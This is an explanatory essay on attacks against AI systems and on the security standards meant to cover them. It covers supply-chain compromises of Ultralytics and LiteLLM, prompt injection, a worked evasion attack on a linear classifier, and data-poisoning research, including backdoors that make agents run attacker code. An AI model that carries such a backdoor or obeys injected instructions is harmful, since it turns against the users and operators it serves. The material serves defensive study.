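# General, AI-specific and domain-specific attacks on AI systems, and the security standards meant to cover them

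## Why one standard cannot easily cover attacks on AI systems

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that produces predictions, decisions, text or other output, usually with a machine-learning model. Engineers fit the model to examples instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The system still runs on ordinary servers and networks, so a thief with a stolen password can get into it like any other computer system. The model adds its own weaknesses, and the setting where the system is used, such as a car, a hospital or a power grid, adds more. Ideally, a single security standard, a document in which experts agree how to protect a class of systems, would deal with all these weaknesses.

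*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), published by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) in March 2023, surveys the standards that might support the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Section 4.1 argues that standardised methods for protecting AI are often hard to identify because "in large part the attacks to be mitigated depend on the application or domain". An application is the job the system does, such as reading traffic signs, and a domain is the field around that job, such as road transport. A method is worth standardising only if many people face the problem it solves. If a hospital and a grid operator face different attacks, a method that works for one may do little for the other.

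But many attacks can be used in more than one field. According to the next sentence of the passage, some attacks are general and affect many systems, while others are very specific but can be directed at many different systems. The sentence adds that "they" often rely on a small set of vulnerabilities peculiar to a domain or an application. "They" could refer to either group, but the natural reading is both. On that reading, the same technique can be used across fields, but the vulnerabilities it exploits are often specific to one domain or application.

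*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), another ENISA publication, gives a medical example, the wireless sensors that patients wear on their bodies. The antennas broadcast in all directions, so an eavesdropper can easily pick up the data and then use it to pose as an authorised member of the network. Eavesdropping and impersonation are old, general attacks, but the way body sensors transmit makes them easy here. A rule requiring everyone to prevent impersonation is right for both the bank and the hospital ward, but it doesn't help the ward secure its antennas.

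Bezombes and colleagues give no cases or counts to support either sentence, and they hedge both ("in large part", "often"). The claim is a judgement about how attacks work, so it has to be checked against actual attacks.

### Two distinctions in one claim

The passage conflates whether an attack needs a learned model with whether it depends on one domain. These questions are easier to handle separately, and there is an example attack for each combination of answers.

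| | Works in any domain | Depends on one domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs no learned model** | A stolen password | Falsified meter readings in a power grid |
| **Needs a learned model** | Data poisoning | A doctored traffic sign |

Using a stolen password is a general attack because it works on computer systems whether or not they contain AI. Falsifying electricity meter readings doesn't require AI either, since false readings would also mislead an operator who balances supply and demand on a spreadsheet. But this attack is domain-specific because it requires meters, and the damage depends on how the grid works.

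Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is an AI-specific attack because it exploits how a model is trained, and it is not limited to any one field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as applicable to every learning paradigm.

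Altering a stop sign so that a car's vision model takes it for a speed limit sign is both an AI-specific and a domain-specific attack. Vassilev and colleagues list this failure among the well-known cases. The attack is AI-specific because it exploits how the model computes its output. It is also domain-specific, meaning that its method or effect depends on one field of use. The same misreading would hurt nobody in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

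Polemi and Praça divide their advice into three layers that nearly match the table: security practices for any computing infrastructure, practices for AI in any industry, and practices for particular sectors. The sector layer has to cover the whole right-hand column, because a company that runs AI in a power grid must worry about false readings as well as its model.

The categories in the table overlap. Bezombes and colleagues, who hold that AI is in essence software, point out that data poisoning is a form of data manipulation and that software quality assurance already has practices against it. They are right that the tampering is the same, but its consequences differ. A false record in a database gives a wrong answer to whoever looks up that record, whereas a false training example can change the model's answers about other things, and removing it afterwards may require retraining the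 model. An attack's category can also change as the attacker makes the attack more specific. Poisoning in general belongs to no domain, but poisoning the images from which a car's model learns to recognize stop signs belongs to road transport.

### The vocabulary of attack

An asset is anything worth protecting, which for an AI system includes the model, its data and the processes around them. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. A threat is the potential cause of a harmful incident. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines a threat in terms of an asset, a threat agent and a harmful action by that agent on that asset. An attack is that action carried out. Suppose a hospital keeps an archive of scans for training a model. The archive is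 an asset, and the lack of any check on who may add scans is a vulnerability. A contractor who might add false scans is a threat agent, and adding them would be an attack.

Older threat catalogues arrange threats in a tree, where forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. ETSI notes that a simple tree does not represent composite attacks well, because they combine several threats. For instance, an attacker often has to intercept data before posing as someone else, as the eavesdropper near the body sensors does. So a committee cannot always write a separate remedy for each threat.

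Security engineers describe an attack's harm by the property it breaks. Confidentiality means that only the right people learn a piece of information. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's function or parameters by querying it, breaks confidentiality. So does membership inference, in which the attacker uses a model's outputs to find out whether a given record was in its training data. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as they should be. Poisoning breaks it, as does evasion, in which the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. Availability means that the system works when people need it. As an example of an attack on availability, Bezombes and colleagues give the "sponge" input, which is designed to increase the model's computing time. A single attack can damage more than one property. For example, ETSI observes that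 enough wrong outputs amount to a loss of availability.

The same three properties apply in every field, but their importance varies. A leak of training records is much more serious when the records are medical files than when they are photographs of public streets.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and may only be able to submit queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and white-box attacks useful for testing a system against the worst case.

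A security claim means little without a threat model. "This model resists evasion" could mean that it resists a researcher who has its parameters, or only someone who can put stickers on physical objects. A general standard can require developers to write a threat model, but it can't specify the contents, because who can get near the system and what they can touch depend on the domain.

### Where attackers can reach a model

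Attackers can target a model at every stage, from data collection through training to use. Suppose developers are building a model to read traffic signs. If they gather photographs from the web, anyone who can publish a picture there may get it into the collection, and Vassilev and colleagues include internet data among the things that attackers can manipulate. The developers then need labels that state what each picture shows. An attacker who controls the labels can mark a stop sign as a speed limit. Without that control, an attacker can still try clean-label poisoning, which involves tampering only with the examples.

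During training, an attacker may target the code, which often uses open-source libraries that outsiders can modify. Many organisations also start from a model that someone else has trained, and a malicious supplier can hide unwanted behaviour in it. In federated learning, many participants jointly train a model by sending updates to a central server, and any one of them can send a harmful update.

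Once a model is in use, attackers mostly work through its inputs and outputs. They may alter something the model sees, such as a sign it has to recognise, or send thousands of queries and study the replies. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model reads so that it follows them against its operator's intent. Backdoor attacks involve both training and use. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the finished model inputs containing that pattern, which it misclassifies. A defence that monitors only training or only use can detect only half of such an attack.

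Some developers keep training a model on data from its daily operation, so people who use the system can influence its training. Bezombes and colleagues consider such systems easy to poison, because checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very hard. They conclude that developers of high-risk systems would have to continuously validate the data, monitor the model and reassess the risk, and perhaps continuously renew the certification. They consider this feasible in concept but still a matter of research. Continuous training is a problem for standards because a certificate describes the model as it was when assessed, and the model keeps changing.

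Every stage also relies on ordinary computing systems, which are open to conventional attacks. An intruder can steal the file containing a model's parameters, for example, without querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional taxonomies, so their long catalogue covers only the bottom row of the table above.

### What a standard can fix

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) adopts the international definition of a technical standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. In security, those rules can cover quite different things.

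A standard can specify a management process, such as who approves new training data, who reads the logs and how often somebody reviews the arrangements. Such rules suit a hospital as well as a carmaker because they don't name specific dangers. But as Bezombes and colleagues point out, compliance with management standards applies to the organisation and not to the system. A company could hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that nobody has tried to fool. A standard can also specify steps for listing assets and threats and scoring the danger, but each organisation that follows them comes out with a different list.

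One standard cannot easily specify controls, meaning specific protective measures, for every AI system. Limiting who can write to the training data makes sense for nearly all systems, but guarding against altered road signs makes sense only for systems that read road signs. Tests need still more detail. A test has to specify which attack the tester carries out and what the tester measures, and it may also need to specify how determined an attacker the system must withstand. One way to measure this is attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs, based on time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

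The last element is the pass mark, such as the share of doctored signs that the model must still read correctly. To set one, a committee has to decide how much failure people can accept. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". The ENISA claim is therefore a weak argument against a common management process but a fairly strong one against a common pass mark.

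Standards bodies already divide the work this way, with horizontal standards for every sector and sector (or vertical) standards for the needs of one field. NIST expects that a horizontal standard will sometimes suit a sector unchanged, but that sectors will often need their own practices, clarifications and adjustments. The EU also has harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the law it covers.

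Bezombes and colleagues recommend that developers analyse each system for its own risks, and that sector standards, where a field needs them, build on horizontal ones. They leave open how far an assessor could judge compliance by horizontal AI standards and how far by sector ones. In *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the report, ENISA also describes this as a point that needs attention.

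Differences between domains are one obstacle to a single standard. Another is that standards need stable threats and repeatable tests, and AI security was weak on both counts in 2023. Standards take a long time to write and stay in force long afterwards, so the threats they cover must not change much in that time. Two laboratories running the same test on the same system must also reach the same verdict, or a buyer cannot rely on a pass. Bezombes and colleagues described adversarial examples, the measurement of robustness and defences against poisoning as active research, with results so hard to compare that it was often unclear what worked under what conditions. Polemi and Praça added that a tester of an AI system does not know all the correct results in advance, which makes it harder to judge whether the system has passed.

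Two years later Vassilev and colleagues still called the range of attacks "rapidly evolving". They noted that designers can often prove a cryptographic algorithm secure under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

NIST warns that a standard that tries to get ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". Yet the same plan places security, terminology and testing methods among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them, though some sub-topics need more study. This is slightly at odds with what NIST's own taxonomy reports about defences, but NIST also considered need and urgency in its ranking, and a topic can be urgent before it is settled. The plan places test datasets and conformity assessment (checking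 a product against a standard) one tier lower, among the topics that need more scientific work first. The 2025 edition of the plan made only minor editorial updates (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

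## Attacks that AI systems share with other computer systems

An AI model runs on ordinary computer hardware and software. Its parameters are stored in the memory of a physical machine, which the developer often rents from a cloud provider. Software libraries load the parameters from a file and run the calculations, and a serving program receives requests and returns answers. An attacker can break into any of these components without knowing anything about machine learning.

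### The layers under a model

Rowhammer is a general attack at the hardware layer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in tightly packed rows. A program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits it has no permission to change. In an AI system, those bits may belong to the model's parameters. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists Rowhammer among the attacks on AI that were missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Rowhammer becomes AI-specific when the attacker uses knowledge of the model to choose bits that will change a particular answer, rather than flipping any bits they can.

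The general attack on the cloud account uses a stolen password or access key, which is a long string that a program presents in place of a password. The attacker can then copy or alter the training data and parameters, or run other programs at the owner's expense.

Libraries are harder to secure because developers take most of them from strangers. A developer who installs a package from a public repository, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), usually also installs the packages it depends on. Any of these may contain an accidental flaw. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that vulnerable packages in the supply chain of large language models (LLMs) had a median of 155 versions per package, 99 of them with at least one known vulnerability. An attacker can also add malicious code to a package, which is called a supply-chain attack.

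The serving interface has the usual weaknesses of web software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from well-known AI projects in which the attack does not involve a model's answer. In Open WebUI, a chat interface, an attacker could use an ordinary request to write files where they did not belong. In LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI services, an attacker could make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose.

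### Why loading a model file can run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a string of bytes. Loading the model reverses this process and is called deserialisation. Loading a file that holds only numbers is fairly safe, but some formats also hold instructions for rebuilding the objects. In Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, a file can name a function and the values to pass to it, and the loading program then calls that function. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs a command on the computer. The command runs during loading, before the model has received any input, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

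Ma and colleagues describe a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models. An attacker could craft a model file in the Trax format that ran code on the machine of anyone who loaded it. They count this as a conventional weakness, a type that security researchers had studied long before language models existed.

Formats such as safetensors store only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so loading a model file in one of these formats doesn't run code hidden in the file. But the numbers can still encode a backdoor that someone planted during training. A scanner that looks for dangerous instructions won't detect the backdoor, because the file contains no instructions.

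### Two compromised libraries

Ultralytics is a Python library for computer vision with almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. On 4 December 2024 a malicious version appeared on PyPI. It downloaded XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency using other people's computers and electricity. The attacker got in through GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and publishes software, by exploiting a previously reported script-injection flaw. In a script injection, the attacker places a command where the automated process expects harmless text, such as the title of a proposed change.

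PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traced the malicious code in the Ultralytics package to a cache of stored files that the build process reused, so the project's own publishing system built and released the infected package. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first bad version stayed up for about 12 hours, and another followed on 5 December and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more directly to PyPI, using an old access token that nobody had revoked.

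The number of victims is unknown, but Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, thought it could be substantial. They also looked into whether a malicious model was involved, but the code in the infected releases did not need one. The attack was relatively mild, since the same access would have let the attacker install something much more harmful than a coin miner.

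The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 did more damage. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated build. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed a PyPI upload token, and two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March.

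LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the code searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, then encrypted and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's name. NHS Digital (2026) warned that the code ran every time Python started in an affected environment, even if no program there used LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, PyPI said 2 hours 32 minutes, and the times in NHS Digital's alert give almost three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, since PyPI runs the repository. It counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time and estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected,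 because the image specified an older version.

One victim was Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told *Fortune* that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026). An OECD summary (2026) gives a similar scale of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines, though an AI system wrote that summary. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, which confirmed the breach but did not answer *Fortune*'s specific questions about the gang's claims. The Next Web (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, reported that the data might include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

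No step in this chain required fooling a model, but the AI setting made the theft more valuable. A program that connects applications to many AI services tends to run on machines that hold the keys to those services, and a company like Mercor holds data that AI developers want to keep secret. Similar attacks have continued. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on a May 2026 incident reports that attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript repository, and of two on PyPI, including the official package of the AI company Mistral.

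PyPI recommends remedies that would suit any software project. Developers can use a lock file, which records a checksum (a short fingerprint) of every package they have accepted, so that the installer rejects any that have changed. They can also refuse packages less than, say, three days old. That delay would have kept out both bad LiteLLM versions, but it also holds back urgent security fixes unless someone exempts them. Maintainers can replace permanent upload tokens with credentials that expire quickly.

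### How much of the harm comes from general attacks

Nobody has a representative count of attacks on AI systems. Each available sample leaves something out, and the omission affects how common general attacks appear to be.

ATLAS collects case studies, which members of the security community can propose (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). It had 33 in October 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and EC-Council, a security training body, later counted 57. Some describe exercises by researchers rather than crimes. MITRE also grades each technique by its evidence: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Contributors choose cases that will interest people who defend AI, so a company that lost its model to an ordinary stolen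 password is less likely to appear. ATLAS is therefore poor evidence of how common a kind of attack is, though it is good evidence that the attack exists.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection, for threats that ATLAS lacked. It classed several of the cases as traditional attacks and others as adversarial ones. Because the search targeted gaps in ATLAS, this mix is weak evidence about incidents in general.

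Ma and colleagues searched three public vulnerability databases for flaws in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 flaws. Five researchers examined each one to see whether an attacker needed a language model to exploit it. Only 41, or 1.4%, met this test, compared with 11 out of 1,229 in an older dataset they cite. Their count may be somewhat low because they left out cases with too little evidence.

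Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used keywords to find 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weaknesses were familiar ones, such as code injection and unsafe deserialisation, and the researchers found no new kind of coding error peculiar to language models. They then drew 100 advisories at random from packages with a definite or possible connection to language models and sorted them into the risk categories of OWASP, a software security foundation. An advisory could fall into several categories, and supply-chain risk applied to 44% of the sample and prompt injection to 18%.

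The 1.4% and 18% figures differ mostly because the two teams counted different things. Ma and colleagues included every flaw in components that AI developers use, many of which have nothing to do with language models, and counted only those where the model was a necessary step in the attack. Shifat and colleagues sampled only packages with some connection to language models and asked which risks were present. The lower figure therefore shouldn't much reassure an organisation that runs a chatbot with access to its files.

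Both studies also count flaws rather than attacks, and attackers never use many of the flaws that researchers report. The databases record defects in code, so they have no obvious place for a failure such as a car's model misreading an altered road sign. These counts would therefore make general flaws look dominant even if attackers were fooling models every day.

Around 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output, and much academic work on evasion uses gradients to find the most effective change. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who did this, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on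 ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that monitor a network for break-ins. The attacker normally can't see inside such a model or even query it, so simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical.

This doesn't show that attackers leave models alone, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed. An attacker can also fool a model without computing gradients, for example through prompt injection, which needs only text. The 41 flaws in the newer dataset are all ways to do harm through a language model, and typically the attacker only has to get the right text into the model's input.

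General attacks have caused some of the best-documented harm to AI systems, but their share of the total harm is unknown. Bezombes and colleagues note that these attacks can affect confidentiality, integrity and availability even more severely than AI-specific attacks.

### The argument that AI is software

Bezombes and colleagues mostly accept the argument that if an AI system is essentially software, existing security standards should protect it. They say that, put simply, what applies to software can apply to AI if someone explains how. They single out ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, the international standards for managing information security and choosing controls, and ISO 9001, the standard for quality management.

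Rules about revoking old credentials and checking packages before installing them already cover what went wrong in the attacks on the Ultralytics and LiteLLM libraries, and AI developers can apply these rules with little change.

Data poisoning is a form of data manipulation, but a quality assurance standard that covers manipulation would not mention poisoning by name, so an AI developer looking for advice on poisoning could miss a measure that helps. Bezombes and colleagues suggest guidance that links the two, either in separate documents or in updates to existing standards. ISO/IEC 27090 has an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks.

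Suppose several hospitals now share the hospital's archive of training scans and label the scans they send. Access control limits who can write to the archive. The group also adds a digital signature by using a secret key to compute a code from the data, and any later change to the data makes the signature check fail. These ordinary controls stop ordinary data manipulation, such as an intruder altering labels in the stored archive, because the intruder would have to get past both.

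But suppose a hospital that is allowed to contribute scans sends false labels, because an employee is dishonest or someone has broken into the hospital's system. The sender has permission to write, and the group signs the data as it arrived, so every check passes and the model learns from false examples. A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the data was accurate.

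The Ultralytics attack exposed the same weakness. PyPI keeps signed records of how certain packages were published. The first infected versions had genuine records from the project's usual build process, so the records could not show whether those versions were safe. The records did help investigators narrow down where the attacker had got in, and the later versions stood out because they had no records.

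Software has a second line of defence, because an expert can open the package and find the code that downloads a coin miner. Poisoned training data is much harder to spot, because each false example may look plausible and the damage comes from their combined effect. Bezombes and colleagues say that checking the quality of the data by hand can become impossible at this scale. They claim only that standards on data manipulation can address poisoning "at least to some extent". The example supports this claim, but those standards leave unaddressed the poisoning that doesn't require the attacker to break in.

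They name other limits too. An AI system includes hardware and infrastructure, so guidance that covers only software will miss an attack like Rowhammer. Quality assurance is harder when nobody can see why a model gives the answers it does. Data and components are also hard to trace, because developers merge data from many sources, transform it and reuse other people's models. ISO 9001 deals with the traceability of processes, but in 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that the traceability of data and AI components was still largely unaddressed. If the hospital group discovers that one contributor sent false labels, it needs to know which scans came from that contributor and which models it trained on them.

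The last difficulty is that machine learning models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so when a model fails, its operator may not know whether an attacker was responsible. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and a small change in an input can greatly change the output. Bezombes and colleagues suggest monitoring measures such as precision (the share of the items a model flags that are correct) and recall (the share of the items it should flag that it does flag). An unusual value could be a sign of an attack, although they concede that this works better against massive attacks than against specific ones. An operator can also add a separate safety system, such as one that switches off a self-driving car in abnormal conditions, but an attacker who can fake those conditions can then stop the car.

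### From a reported flaw to a patch

The software industry's common routine for dealing with flaws helps show how far AI can be treated as software. Someone reports a flaw to the people who maintain the product. An authorised organisation gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number, and the record lists the product and affected versions. The flaw also gets a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) type, which describes the kind of mistake, and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The maintainers then release a patch to correct the flaw, and users install it. For example, the Trivy compromise became CVE-2026-33634, with a score of 8.8 according to the security company Aviatrix.

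The routine has problems even with ordinary software. Different bodies can score the same flaw, so anyone compiling statistics has to decide whose score to use. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models find software flaws, uses the score from the organisation that issued the record, or the US government's score if there is none. With the set of issuers held fixed, the share of records scoring 7 or more rose from 38% in 2023 to 57% between July and October 2026. The score is less useful for deciding what to patch first when more than half of all flaws count as high or critical. The number of records that credit an AI system with finding the flaw also grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026, which means more work for maintainers.

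Some flaws that involve a model fit the routine quite well. In Langroid, a framework for building language-model agents, an attacker could induce an agent to write a malicious expression, which another part of the program then executed. This flaw belongs to a specific product, and the code to repair is the part that executes whatever the model writes. Ma and colleagues found that 65.9% of their 41 flaws belonged to established injection and execution types. They rated 51.2% of the 41 as critical, a larger share than among conventional flaws, but the size of the difference is unclear because their abstract gives 30.3% and their main text 35.1%.

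Shifat and colleagues discuss a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing library. Its advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but no field shows that the attack involves prompt templates and text generated by a model. A security team that wants to find every flaw an attacker could reach through a chatbot therefore has to read the advisories one by one.

CWE-1427 is a more specific type that covers products that build a prompt from outside text without properly separating that text from their own instructions. With a database, a programmer can fix the corresponding mistake by sending the command and the user's data separately. A language model receives both as one sequence of text, so no equally complete fix is available. Maintainers can reduce the danger by filtering the input or removing the model's permission to delete files. But a CVE record is supposed to name the version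 that fixes the flaw, and that version may only make the flaw less harmful.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that such flaws are hard to patch. They ran five automated repair tools, each with four different language models, on the flaws in their dataset. The success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both, so they left the flaw exploitable or broke the feature. Human maintainers, whom the experiment did not test, might do better. But they face the same conflict between security and function, because the feature often consists of letting the model do something that an attacker would also like it to do.

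CWE-1039 fits the routine of labelling and fixing flaws worst. It covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle inputs altered to deceive them. Every widely used image classifier has this weakness to some degree, so the label does little to distinguish a bad product from a good one. There is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, but other inputs will fool the new version, and it may make mistakes on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

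Flaws in AI systems are also hard to score. The CVSS base score, which databases usually publish, describes a flaw independently of where people use the product. Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but the published score stays the same. The harm from an image classifier's error depends largely on those circumstances.

Some researchers have built separate catalogues for flaws in model behaviour. *InjectLab* (2025) describes one called AVID, which uses a structure like CVE's to record weaknesses such as membership inference and leaks of training data. Buyers can use such a catalogue to learn that a model has a known weakness, even if no corrected version is available.

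## Attacks that exploit what a model has learned

An attacker can fool, copy or corrupt a model without a stolen password or an infected software package. The operator has to let people send inputs to the model and read its answers, and the developer has to collect training data. AI-specific attacks use this access, so controls that keep intruders out do little against them.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained model an altered input. The model processes it the same way as any other input but produces the wrong decision.

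A linear classifier is the easiest place to see how small alterations can do this. Suppose it has to decide whether a picture shows a stop sign. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. If x is the list of pixel brightnesses and w is the list of weights, the score is w·x + b. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else".

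The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount e. If d is the list of changes, the new score is

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

so the attack shifts the score by w·d, which is the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel. No term in that sum can be larger than e times the absolute value of the weight. To reach this limit on every pixel at once, the attacker darkens the pixels that have positive weights by e and brightens the pixels that have negative weights by e. Every term then lowers the score, and the total shift is

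e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and the mean absolute weight is 0.02, the absolute weights add up to 200. With e = 0.03, the attacker can shift the score by 0.03 × 200 = 6, provided no pixel is already too dark or too bright to change by that much. A stop sign that scored 4 then scores −2, and the classifier gets it wrong. A change of just over 0.02 per pixel would have been enough.

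Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter. If every weight has a size of 0.02 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.06 (one standard deviation). A developer who tests the classifier on grainy pictures would conclude that it is very robust. The attack is also weaker with fewer inputs. With 100 pixels and the same mean weight, even the attacker's best choice shifts the score by only 0.06.

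Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction worst for the model. People can still read such digits.

For small changes to an image, a deep neural network's gradient plays the same role as the pixel weights in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and changed every pixel by the same amount. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They concluded that deep networks fail on such images because the networks behave too much like linear models.

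That conclusion is doubtful. A common kind of deep network divides its possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version would usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is much less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The derivation still proves that simple models with many inputs are vulnerable and leads to an attack that works on deep networks, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

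The control that ought to stop a bad input is input validation, in which a program rejects values of the wrong type, length or range. It doesn't help here because every pixel in the altered picture has a permitted value. To reject the picture, the validator would have to know what it really shows, and the operator installed the model to find that out. (How far an attacker can change each value in practice depends on the application.)

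### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the examples, and a false example affects the parameters in the same way as a true one. In a backdoor attack on a language model, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, which may be an odd phrase. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to undo what the model has learned about it.

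Signatures and access controls don't stop a contributor who has permission to add data, such as the hospital that sends false labels to a shared archive. The developer's final tests often don't detect the attack either, because the test data doesn't contain the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large language model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text, so size seemed to offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller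 sizes on half or twice as much.

Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

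The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

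People often repeat the figure of 250 without mentioning its limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

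In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

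The backdoor survived, and it was most successful when the trigger was an ordinary file path of a kind that would occur on the victim's own machine. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent read, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

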